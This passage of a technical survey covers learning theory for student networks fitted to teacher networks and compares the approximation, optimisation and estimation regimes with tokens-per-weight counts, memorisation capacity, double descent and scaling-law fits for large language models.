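2. Since σ is increasing, changing any one cosine changes the loss at a non-zero rate. At a stationary point w therefore can't have any part outside the span of the target directions, and the squares add up to exactly 1.
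3. On that sphere, the rate at which the loss changes with uⱼ must be the same multiple of uⱼ for every j. For these activations the ratio of the rate to the cosine takes each value only once, so all the cosines are equal.

This covers tanh, the sigmoid, softplus (a smooth relative of ReLU) and, with a small modification, ReLU itself.

For erf, the lowest loss of a one-unit student is k/3 − (2k²/π)·arcsin(1/(2k)), which is 0 for k = 1 and about 0.015k for large k. The mean square of the target is k/3, so one unit leaves at most 4.5% of it unexplained. The fit is this close because erf is nearly linear, with the linear part of each target unit accounting for 95.5% of that unit's mean square. The sum of these linear parts is also linear, so a single unit with small incoming weights can approximate it.

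ReLU units are much harder to average with a single unit. The loss of a one-unit student grows as k², because a sum of k ReLU units has a mean output of about 0.4k, and one unit without a bias can't produce a constant. For large k, the student's mean squared error is about 68% of the target's mean square.

### Copying and averaging

When the student has several units, Şimşek and colleagues assign each one its own group of target units and give it the best one-unit setting for that group. A student unit assigned a single target unit copies it, and one assigned several averages them. For erf, they proved that every such copy-average setting is a stationary point. This holds because erf is an odd function, so units with perpendicular incoming weights have uncorrelated outputs. The gradient for each student unit then depends only on its own group, and the total loss is the sum of the groups'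 losses.

Here are the losses for a target with four units, whose mean square is 1.333.

| Student units | Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | averages all four | 0.057 |
| 2 | one copies, one averages three | 0.041 |
| 2 | each averages two | 0.046 |
| 2 | each copies one, two left out | 0.667 |
| 3 | two copy, one averages two | 0.023 |
| 3 | each copies one, one left out | 0.333 |

Leaving out a target unit raises the loss by 1/3, far more than adding it to a group does. The increase from adding a unit also shrinks as the group grows, from 0.023 for the second unit to 0.017 for the third and 0.016 for the fourth. One large group therefore gives a lower loss than several medium ones. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the best copy-average setting always copies m − 1 target units and averages the remaining k − m + 1.

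Its loss is roughly 0.015(k − m + 1), which falls linearly as m grows. For a target with 100 units, a student needs 51 units to halve the loss of a one-unit student. The loss has no approximation rate in the usual sense, because all target units matter equally and each additional copy reduces the loss by about the same amount.

### Where gradient flow ends up

The copy-average settings might not include the best network of a given size, and training might not reach them. Şimşek and colleagues ran gradient flow on the population loss from 20 random starts for each pair of widths. The thresholds below come from students with 8, 12 and 16 units.

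| Student width | Where gradient flow ended | Setting with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.46k | best copy-average setting, from every start | no other setting appeared |
| 0.46k to 0.6k | copy-average or perturbed copies | copy-average |
| 0.6k to 0.75k | perturbed copies, from every start | copy-average |
| above 0.75k | perturbed copies, from every start | perturbed copies |

In the "perturbed copies" setting, each student unit approximately copies a different target unit. With 8 student units and 9 target units, exact copies would leave a loss of 0.333, while the perturbed copies reach a loss below the 0.023 of the copy-average setting. The small deviations from exact copies therefore remove more than nine tenths of the error.

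When the network's width m is between 0.6k and 0.75k, training always stops at a setting that is worse than one we can write down by hand. The gap is entirely optimisation error, as it was for the kinks that never reach a sample. When m is close to k, the copy-average setting is no longer a local minimum. As m grows with k − m fixed, it becomes a saddle, a stationary point with a downhill direction, so gradient flow leaves it.

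In narrow students, copying develops in stages. With 64 target units, all the student units first move towards the one-unit solution. Then all but one turn towards a single target unit each, while the remaining student unit turns away from the target units that the others are copying. It finally becomes perpendicular to those target units, which leaves an exact copy-average setting.

Much of this picture is an observation. All the rows below assume Gaussian inputs and perpendicular target units of equal strength.

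| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The best single unit is an average | proved for erf, tanh, sigmoid, softplus and ReLU |
| Copy-average settings are stationary points | proved for erf, false for activations in general |
| The best of them copies m − 1 units | proved for erf |
| It is the best network of its size if m is a small enough fraction of k | conjecture for erf |
| Gradient flow reaches it below 0.46k | observed for erf |

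ReLU students behaved similarly in the experiments, but the averaging unit pointed slightly away from the copied ones instead of being perpendicular to them, and some runs failed to converge. For students with 12 units, the lowest loss came from a near copy-average setting when the target had 32 units, and from perturbed copies when it had 16 or 24. Şimşek and colleagues suggest using these patterns to choose starting weights when compressing a large network into a smaller one. It is an open question whether this works for targets without perpendicular, equally strong units.

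### A student as wide as its target

When m = k, zero loss is possible, but training often fails to reach it. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies students and targets of equal width, with the width proportional to the number of inputs d, all outgoing weights fixed at the same value, and one fresh sample per training step. The student first matches the linear part of the target, after a number of steps proportional to d, and then the quadratic part, after about d² steps. At this point no student unit resembles any one target unit, because the student's incoming weights match the target's only up to a rotation. A kernel method learns the same quadratic approximation from about d² samples.

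For ReLU, the linear and quadratic parts make up about 97% of the variance of a unit, so most of the loss is gone before any unit lines up with its counterpart. At a fixed step size, the number of steps before units start to line up grows like k^(1 + r/2), up to logarithms, where r is the lowest degree above 2 in the activation's Hermite expansion. For tanh r is 3, and for ReLU it is 4. Doubling both the width and the number of inputs therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 5.7 for tanh and 8 for ReLU. Zhou and colleagues derived this growth rate with an approximation, and it agreed with their simulations of networks with up to 560 units and inputs.

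A student ReLU unit can end up pointing along −v when the target unit points along v. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the outputs of these two units differ only by a linear function, and the other student units can largely compensate for that difference by changing direction slightly.

This compensation creates the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found in such networks. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sort them into families by the number of student units that point the wrong way. In each family the other units have tilted just enough to cancel the gradient, so the reversed ones can't turn back. Beyond a certain number of reversed units, the tilt needed is so large that the arrangement becomes unstable. Huang and colleagues derived exact equations for each family's loss, and these don't depend on the number of inputs.

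They then followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for a target with 17 ReLU units. With 17 or 18 student units, many runs ended at a few separate loss levels above zero, close to the calculated ones. With 19, nearly all the runs ended near zero. Two extra units were enough in this case to remove most of the difficulty, whereas the kernel theorems require vastly more.

### Strong and weak target units

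If the target's units differ in strength, some are more useful for the student to copy than others. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study a target in which unit p has an outgoing weight proportional to p^(−β), with β above 1/2. For β = 1, the strengths are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The activation is an even function with no quadratic part, so its lowest non-constant part has degree 4 or more.

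Averaging target units helps little with such an activation. If the activation is the pure fourth-degree Hermite polynomial and the target has two equally strong units, a student unit that copies one of them removes half of the loss. A student unit that points midway between them has a cosine of 1/√2 with each. The fourth power of that is 1/4, so the unit removes only an eighth of the loss, even with the best outgoing weight. The best strategy is essentially to copy the strongest target units and ignore the rest.

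Training does this by itself, one unit after another. For the fourth-degree activation, the process runs as follows.

1. A student unit starts in a random direction. The square q of its cosine with a given target direction is then about 1/d.
2. While q is small, it grows at the rate dq/dt ≈ 8aq², where a is the strength of the target unit. The solution is q(t) = q₀/(1 − 8aq₀t), which shoots up near the time 1/(8aq₀).
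3. With q₀ = 0.001 and a = 1, this time is 125. Halfway there, q has only reached 0.002, and after 99% of the time it is still just 0.1. The alignment then completes almost at once.
4. The student unit's outgoing weight now grows quickly to match a. That part of the error vanishes from the gradient, so the other student units stop responding to it and can align with other directions.

The network learns stronger target units first, and the time it takes to learn unit p is proportional to p^β. Random differences between the starting directions can change the order slightly.

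Although each step is abrupt, the total loss falls smoothly when there are many steps. For β = 1 and many target units, copying the strongest unit removes 61% of the initial loss, the next one 15% and the third 7%. After p units, the remaining loss is about p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1). Since p grows like t^(1/β), the loss falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β), which is 1/t for β = 1. Ren and colleagues offer this as an idealised account of how many sudden improvements can produce smooth scaling laws, like those measured in language models.

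The loss follows the power law until the student runs out of units. With m units, the loss stops at a floor of order (m/log m)^(1−2β), so for β = 1 doubling the width roughly halves the floor. The table gives the factors needed to halve the floor or the loss above it, ignoring logarithms.

| β | Width | Training time | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
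| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The number of samples grows faster than the training time because each step uses one fresh sample, and learning a weaker unit reliably requires smaller steps. If the step size shrinks in proportion to the strength of the weakest unit the network should learn, learning unit p takes about p^(2β) steps.

With a fixed amount of computation, a wider student leaves less for training. The best balance lowers the floor and the loss from unfinished training together, which happens when training time grows like m^β, where m is the student's width. For β = 0.8, halving the loss takes eight times as much computation, with a student 3.2 times as wide trained for 2.5 times as long. Ren and colleagues trained students on a target with 1,024 units and 2,048 inputs and found a slope close to this prediction but slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of target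 units.

### What the guarantee costs

This theorem covers both what a student too small for its target can represent and what training finds. The floor on the error is essentially an approximation error, since m units can't line up with more than m perpendicular directions, and gradient descent reaches it up to a logarithmic factor. For β = 1 the root-mean-square error falls like m^(−1/2) without the logarithm, which is Barron's original rate. Gentile and Welper's exponent was at most 1/24, but their units stay near their starting points, while the student units here turn all the way to the target's directions.

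To learn the p strongest target units, the student needs about p log p units. The logarithmic factor comes from the random start, because each target unit needs a student unit that starts out well enough aligned with it and is not already matched to another target unit.

The other conditions are more restrictive. The target must be a network with the same activation as the student and perpendicular directions, and the inputs must be Gaussian. The student's weights must start extremely small so that its units don't disturb one another early on. The number of inputs must be far larger than the number of units. With ten target units, at least ten student units, a 10% failure probability and all constants set to 1, the theorem requires more than 10³² inputs. The simulation with 2,048 inputs suggests the actual requirement is far lower.

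For the fourth-degree activation, the required number of samples is of order d³ times a power of k, divided by the square of the weakest strength to be learned. In the kernel regime, it is of order d⁴.

For quadratic activations, we can calculate the approximation error exactly. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, use the activation t² − 1, for which the population loss is the squared distance between two matrices, one built from the student's weights and one from the target's. A student with m units has a matrix of rank at most m. By a classical theorem, the closest such matrix keeps the m strongest directions of the target's matrix and drops the others. For β = 1 and a very wide target, the remaining error is 5.8% of the initial loss with 10 units and 3.0% with 20.

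Ben Arous and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the population loss reaches that solution as the number of inputs grows, with a failure probability of order 1/m². It learns the directions in order of strength, each after a time inversely proportional to its strength, and the loss follows the same power laws in time and width as in the work of Ren and colleagues. The target's units don't have to be perpendicular, because any quadratic target can be rewritten with perpendicular directions. For β above 1/2, about d samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a kernel method needs about d². The d-sample bound is for a version of stochastic gradient descent that keeps the student's incoming weights perpendicular and adjusts their sizes in a separate step at the end.

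If β is below 1/2, the weak units together make up too much of the target to ignore. The remaining loss is about 1 − (m/k)^(1−2β) of the initial loss, so the student's width must grow in proportion to the target's to reach a given fraction. For β = 0.25, a student half as wide as the target leaves 29%, and one a tenth as wide leaves 68%. With equal strengths (β = 0), the loss falls linearly with the student's width, as in the copy-average settings.

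*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds similar limits when the training set is finite. Above a minimum width, gradient flow on a regularised training loss always finds the same solution. Below it, the solution depends on the width. The paper's calculations suggest but do not prove that this solution is the best one for its width.

### When a narrower student predicts better

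With noisy samples, a wider student can also do worse. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate the lowest average error that any method could reach from n samples, even one that knows everything about the target except its incoming weights. Each target unit that the method learns adds about d/n to this error, because the method has to estimate the unit's d incoming weights from the data. Each unit that it leaves out adds the square of that unit's strength.

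A target unit is therefore worth learning only if its squared strength exceeds roughly d/n. With strengths p^(−β), this holds for about the first (n/d)^(1/(2β)) units, which Nguyen and Barbier call the effective width. Suppose the target has 100 units and 200 inputs, β = 1 and all constants are 1. Then 20,000 samples are enough to learn about 10 units, and learning all 100 takes 2 million. Until all the units are learned, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. After that it takes ten times as many, because more data only refines units already found. The slower rate has the same exponent as the sample law of Ren and colleagues.

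In this theory, the weaker units emerge abruptly. Below a critical signal strength, no method can detect a unit, and just above it, the best estimate is already substantially aligned with the true direction. This jump depends on the activation having no quadratic part, and a single ReLU unit has no such threshold.

Nguyen and Barbier tested the consequences by using Adam to train students on a target with these widths and the activation tanh(2t). With 40,000 samples, a student narrower than the target had a lower test error than one with all 100 units. The full-width student is exactly wide enough for the target and, with about 20,000 weights, is under-parametrised relative to the samples. Its extra error is estimation error, because the additional units fit noise and target units too weak to detect. As the student's width m increased, the test error fell roughly like m^(1−2β) up to the best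 width, then rose.

The theory rests on an argument from statistical physics that Nguyen and Barbier call heuristic. They checked the predicted errors by simulation, but started the sampler at the target's own weights for the units it was supposed to learn, so the simulation doesn't confirm the effective width. Adam left about 5% of the weakest units unlearned even with plenty of data. Nguyen and Barbier can't tell whether their training settings caused this or whether efficient algorithms have a higher threshold than the theoretical one.

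Gradient descent can need more data than the best algorithm. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, consider a student with one unit learning the target (v·x)². The best known efficient method starts to detect the direction v at 0.5 samples per input dimension. They predict a threshold of about 6 for gradient descent from a random start, and their simulations agree. With 1,000 input dimensions, that is about 6,000 samples instead of 500. Below the threshold, the student can still lower its training loss without finding v.

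## Where large models stand between the two regimes

The student networks in the previous section had targets we could write down. Large language models learn to continue text, and nobody knows exactly which function they should compute. We can still count their weights and training samples, which is the simplest way to try to tell which theory applies to them.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 0 would require certainty about every token. Pretraining lowers this loss on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set, such as questions with good answers.

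### Tokens per weight

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a larger model and more text. Their result, the Chinchilla rule, was about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now train on far more text per weight, partly because a small model that trains for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 models whose developers disclose both the number of weights and the number of training tokens. For ordinary models the median is about 6,800 tokens per weight below a billion weights, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion.

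Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only a small share of the weights is active for it. The table uses figures from the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, and from two reports by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight | Tokens per active weight |
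|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.1 billion | 5 trillion | 4,700 | same |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9.0 billion | 22 trillion | 2,400 | same |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 35 billion | 22 trillion | 630 | same |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 15 trillion | 40 | 640 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 60 | 2,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

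All seven models have more training tokens than weights, even if we count every weight. The total number of weights is the fairer comparison because a mixture of experts can store information in all its weights, though it uses only some of them at a time.

Zhou and colleagues note that large language models see most of their inputs only once or twice. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that the older Pythia models, for example, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is just under one pass through their text collection, or one and a half passes after duplicates are removed.

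Fine-tuning can reverse the ratio, so that weights outnumber tokens. Fine-tuning K2-Horizon 7B on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 2.5 million tokens for 9 billion weights, or 3,600 weights per token, so the model would be heavily over-parametrised relative to these samples. Large-scale fine-tuning is closer to the borderline. The K2 Team fine-tuned its largest model on 330 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the model's 379 billion weights, and the 7B model on 250 billion tokens, or 28 per weight.

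### How much a weight can store

These counts are crude. The amount of text in a token varies between tokenisers. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a model that trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenisers its developers compared. Tokens also depend on one another, so a token that the model can already predict from the others adds almost no constraint. Some weight counts leave out the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors, which hold 55% of the weights in the smallest model of Huang and colleagues.

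Counting bits avoids some of these problems. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random text, which they could only memorise, to measure how many bits a weight can store.

1. They drew strings of 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704.
2. They trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models), with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on these strings for a million steps.
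3. A model that gives a string the probability p makes it possible to compress that string to −log₂ p bits. The difference from 704 is the number of bits that the model has memorised about it.
4. They added up these bits over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and its maximum is the model's capacity.

The capacity was roughly proportional to the number of weights. It averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These are lower bounds, since gradient descent may fail to find weights that store more. At this capacity, memorising one random token takes about three weights.

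*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower value, 0.78 bits per weight, from a similar experiment with random labels. The experiment measured the most that models of six widths could store, and the value is the slope of the line through these maxima. The two experiments differ in the task, the size of the models and the training, so there is probably no single capacity per weight.

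Even the higher value rules out an exact fit in pretraining. Suppose an ideal predictor could bring the loss on ordinary text down to 0.5, far below the 1.35 that Huang and colleagues' formula predicts for a model with 100 billion weights. A loss of 0.5 is 0.72 bits per token, and to fit the text exactly the model would have to memorise those bits, because nothing in the context predicts them. This comes to 15 bits per weight for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about four times the measured capacity, and 750 bits per weight for a model with 1,040 tokens per weight, about 200 times the capacity.

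The fine-tuning example is at the other extreme. Its 2.5 million tokens contain at most 45 million bits, even if they are completely random. At 3.6 bits per weight, 12.5 million weights could store them, which is 0.14% of the model.

### Crossing the point of exact fit

As a network grows past the size at which it can just fit its training samples, its error on new inputs can rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) credits Mikhail Belkin and colleagues with presenting it in 2019.

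A linear model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of W independent, normally distributed inputs, and the 100 training outputs are pure noise with variance 1. The best prediction is always 0, and any other prediction adds to the population loss. Below 99 weights, the fit with the lowest training loss adds W/(99 − W) on average. Above 101 weights, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights adds 100/(W − 101) on average. Gradient descent from zero finds this fit, for the same reason that wide networks in the kernel regime end at the exact fit closest to their starting point.

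| Weights W | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added loss | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 weights there is only one exact fit, and it usually needs very large weights to pass through every noisy sample. With 1,000 weights, small changes spread over many weights are enough. The added loss is proportional to the variance of the noise. Consistent with this, *The Effect of Label Noise* reports that wrong labels raise the peak in neural networks. It also reports that the peak can appear as the number of samples or the training time grows.

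In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), fully connected networks trained to recognise handwritten digits first fitted all their training images at 27,562 weights, about 2.8 per image. Accuracy on new images was 95.4% at that size and continued to rise, reaching 96.9% at 93 weights per image. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the error of convolutional networks peaked near the size at which they began to fit their training data, then fell steadily. The largest network, with 4.15 million weights, reached 72.0% accuracy.

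The number of weights at the peak can differ from the number of samples. Diffusion models, which generate images, train on several noisy versions of each image. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a simplified diffusion model with fixed random hidden units and finds the peak where the number of units is about n × m, for n images and m noisy versions of each.

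Morris and colleagues trained language models on larger and larger sets of strings. The error on new strings peaked when the information in the set, measured in bits, began to exceed the model's capacity. Their explanation is that a model that can no longer memorise each string separately has to share information between strings, which makes it find patterns. They saw the same effect on ordinary text. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete theory of the peak for neural networks in general.

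By these estimates, the model in a pretraining run is far too small for an exact fit, so we wouldn't expect a peak. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports none in its experiments with language models, but this is weak evidence because the method recorded the best loss reached so far, which would hide a peak, and the sizes were far enough apart to miss a narrow one. The peak doesn't imply that smaller models are safer when data is scarce. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that larger models did better even when they were overfitting data they had seen many times.

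### Measuring the effect of size

If models are too small to fit their data, their loss should depend on their size in some regular way. The usual formula for the loss of a model with N weights after D tokens of training is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is a floor that neither size nor data can lower. As D grows without limit, the last term vanishes, leaving E and the effect of size, while E and the effect of data remain as N grows without limit. To fit the five constants, researchers train models of many sizes on the same number of tokens, and one size on many different numbers of tokens.

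In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of weights and tokens add up. They used 404 published runs, known as Farseer, with 100 million to 6.4 billion weights and 1 to 512 billion tokens, and 134 runs of their own. They found that the benefit of extra weights depends on the number of tokens, which it wouldn't if the formula were right, and that increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power k corrects this and makes predictions for larger runs 1.5 to 3 times as accurate. With unlimited data, the size term then falls with exponent αk.

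Huang and colleagues fitted an equivalent formula to 128 results from models with 60 to 271 million weights. It predicted the loss of a model with 778 million to within 0.3%. But the exponents from these fits differ widely:

| Runs | Formula | Floor E | Size exponent | Weights needed to halve the size term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | sum | 0.45 | 0.27 | 13 times as many |
| Farseer | sum raised to a power | 0.03 | 0.13 | 200 |
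| Videau and colleagues | sum | 1.75 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Videau and colleagues | sum raised to a power | 1.14 | 0.23 | 21 |
| Huang and colleagues | sum raised to a power | 0.5 | 0.11 | 490 |

The exponent is uncertain because a larger exponent with a higher floor can give nearly the same losses. For example, a size term of 1.75/N^0.112 with a floor of 0.5 and one of 0.86/N^0.27 with a floor of 1.39 give the same loss at both ends of a tenfold range of sizes, and differ by less than 1% in the middle. Only runs close to the floor could distinguish them, and Videau and colleagues say that none of theirs come close enough. The exponent also depends on which weights are counted. When Huang and colleagues included all the weights, their exponent rose from 0.11 to 0.24 with about the same quality of fit.

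The formula of Huang and colleagues is more reliable for predicting losses than for identifying their causes. For a model with 680 million weights (not counting the conversion tables) and 1,000 tokens per weight, it gives a loss of about 1.96. Unlimited data would lower this loss by 0.05, whereas doubling the weights would lower it by about 0.1. These figures are extrapolations, because the runs used to fit the formula had at most 400 different tokens per weight. If the formula holds, size limits many current models more than data does. A loss that keeps falling with size also suggests that these models are under-parametrised relative to the target.

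### Separating data from training time

In a single pass through the data, more tokens also mean more training steps, so the data term mixes estimation error with optimisation error. Each step uses fresh text, so on average its gradient equals the gradient of the population loss. A model that has seen too few tokens may therefore be far from its best weights because it has taken too few steps, which is optimisation error.

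Repeating the data separates the effect of extra training steps from the effect of new text. Huang and colleagues estimate that, for their model with 134 million weights, four passes through the same text are worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes through fresh text. Most of the benefit of extra tokens in that range therefore came from the extra steps.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) measures training time as the sum of the step sizes. For eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, Liu and Gore fitted the loss during training as a constant divided by the cube root of this time, plus the loss that would remain after unlimited training. They then split that remaining loss into a part that falls like 1/width, a part that falls like 1/depth and a floor. When they let the exponent of time vary, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for the four models they checked, close to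 1/3. The split between width and depth is less certain because it rests on only six models.

### Is the size exponent an approximation rate?

*From Approximation to Emergence* interprets the size term as approximation error and the data term as estimation error, but describes a power law of this kind as a local fit, not a universal theorem. The size term may also contain optimisation error, because with unlimited data it gives the loss that training reaches at a given size. That loss can be higher than the loss of the best weights, as it was for students somewhat narrower than their teacher.

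Zhao and Ren (2026) derive the exponent from approximation theory in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Their error bound falls as N^(−γs/d), where s is the target's smoothness, d is the input dimension and γ measures how much the network reuses its weights. This is the ordinary approximation rate when γ = 1, and it matches the doubled rate of very deep networks when γ = 2. If the loss behaves like a squared error, its exponent is 2γs/d. For γ = 1 and s = 1, the exponents 0.27 and 0.13 would then mean that d is about 7 and 15, respectively.

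A language model takes thousands of tokens as input, so d can't be the literal number of inputs and would have to be the number of independent ways in which text varies. Unless d and s are measured separately, the theory can be made to fit any exponent by choosing their ratio afterwards. Like the earlier rates, the bound is for the worst case.

Molecules offer a better test. Moving or rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a network with this symmetry built in has six fewer dimensions to cover. Zhao and Ren calculate that reducing d from 30 to 24, for example, should raise the approximation exponent by 25%. Because we know the change in d in advance, an experiment could show that this prediction is wrong.

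Liu and Gore offer a rival explanation in which the exponents don't depend on the text. A model of width m has to represent far more than m features, so their directions overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of about 1/m, and this interference leaves an error of that order. The layers act like similar estimators whose independent errors average out, leaving an error of order 1/depth. The number of weights, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. For a given N, the loss is lowest when width and depth both grow like N^(1/3), so the loss above the floor falls like N^(−1/3).

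A third family of explanations starts from power laws in the data. Models learn the most frequent or important patterns first, as the students in the previous section did when the target's units had unequal strengths. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent of the data term without fitting, using only how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched training runs on two text collections. Liu and Gore put the predicted exponents at 0.14 to 0.19 and reply that these values describe early training, after which the exponent rises to about 1/3.

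The evidence on size can't settle this dispute. Liu and Gore show that an exponent of 1/3 fits the Farseer runs well, and Videau and colleagues obtain 0.27 or 0.13 from the same runs, depending on the formula. Exponents that differ between text collections would count against Liu and Gore's account, but at present changing the formula shifts the exponent about as much as changing the runs. It is well established that the loss falls with size, but the idea that its exponent is a smoothness divided by a dimension is still a hypothesis.

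### Why neither set of theorems applies directly

Developers usually stop pretraining when the token budget runs out, well before the loss stops falling. The K2 Team held the step size constant to the end of pretraining for five of its six models, then averaged the last few saved versions of the weights. Because training stops early, approximation theorems, which describe the best weights, give only a lower limit on the loss. Statistical guarantees that assume the lowest possible training loss don't apply. Proofs that training reaches an exact fit don't apply either, because pretraining never reaches one.

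The hidden units also move, which rules out the kernel regime. Du and colleagues' proof that a network stays in that regime requires at least 10¹⁹ units for 1,000 samples. In K2-Horizon 7B, a typical hidden layer has 12,288 units and 4,096 inputs, a ratio of three to one. That ratio is closer to the proportional widths that Zhou and colleagues study, but their results assume a single hidden layer and a known teacher, so they don't cover transformers that learn from text.

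Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples looks more like the over-parametrised regime, since the weights far outnumber the tokens. However, it starts from pretrained weights, and the proofs need random ones. The kernel approximation may still be good if the weights hardly move, which one can check by measuring how much the kernel changes during training. Unlike the squared loss, the loss −ln p cannot reach zero with finite weights, because the model would have to give the correct token a probability p of exactly 1. Even a model that could memorise every example therefore never fits them exactly, and its weights depend on when training stops.
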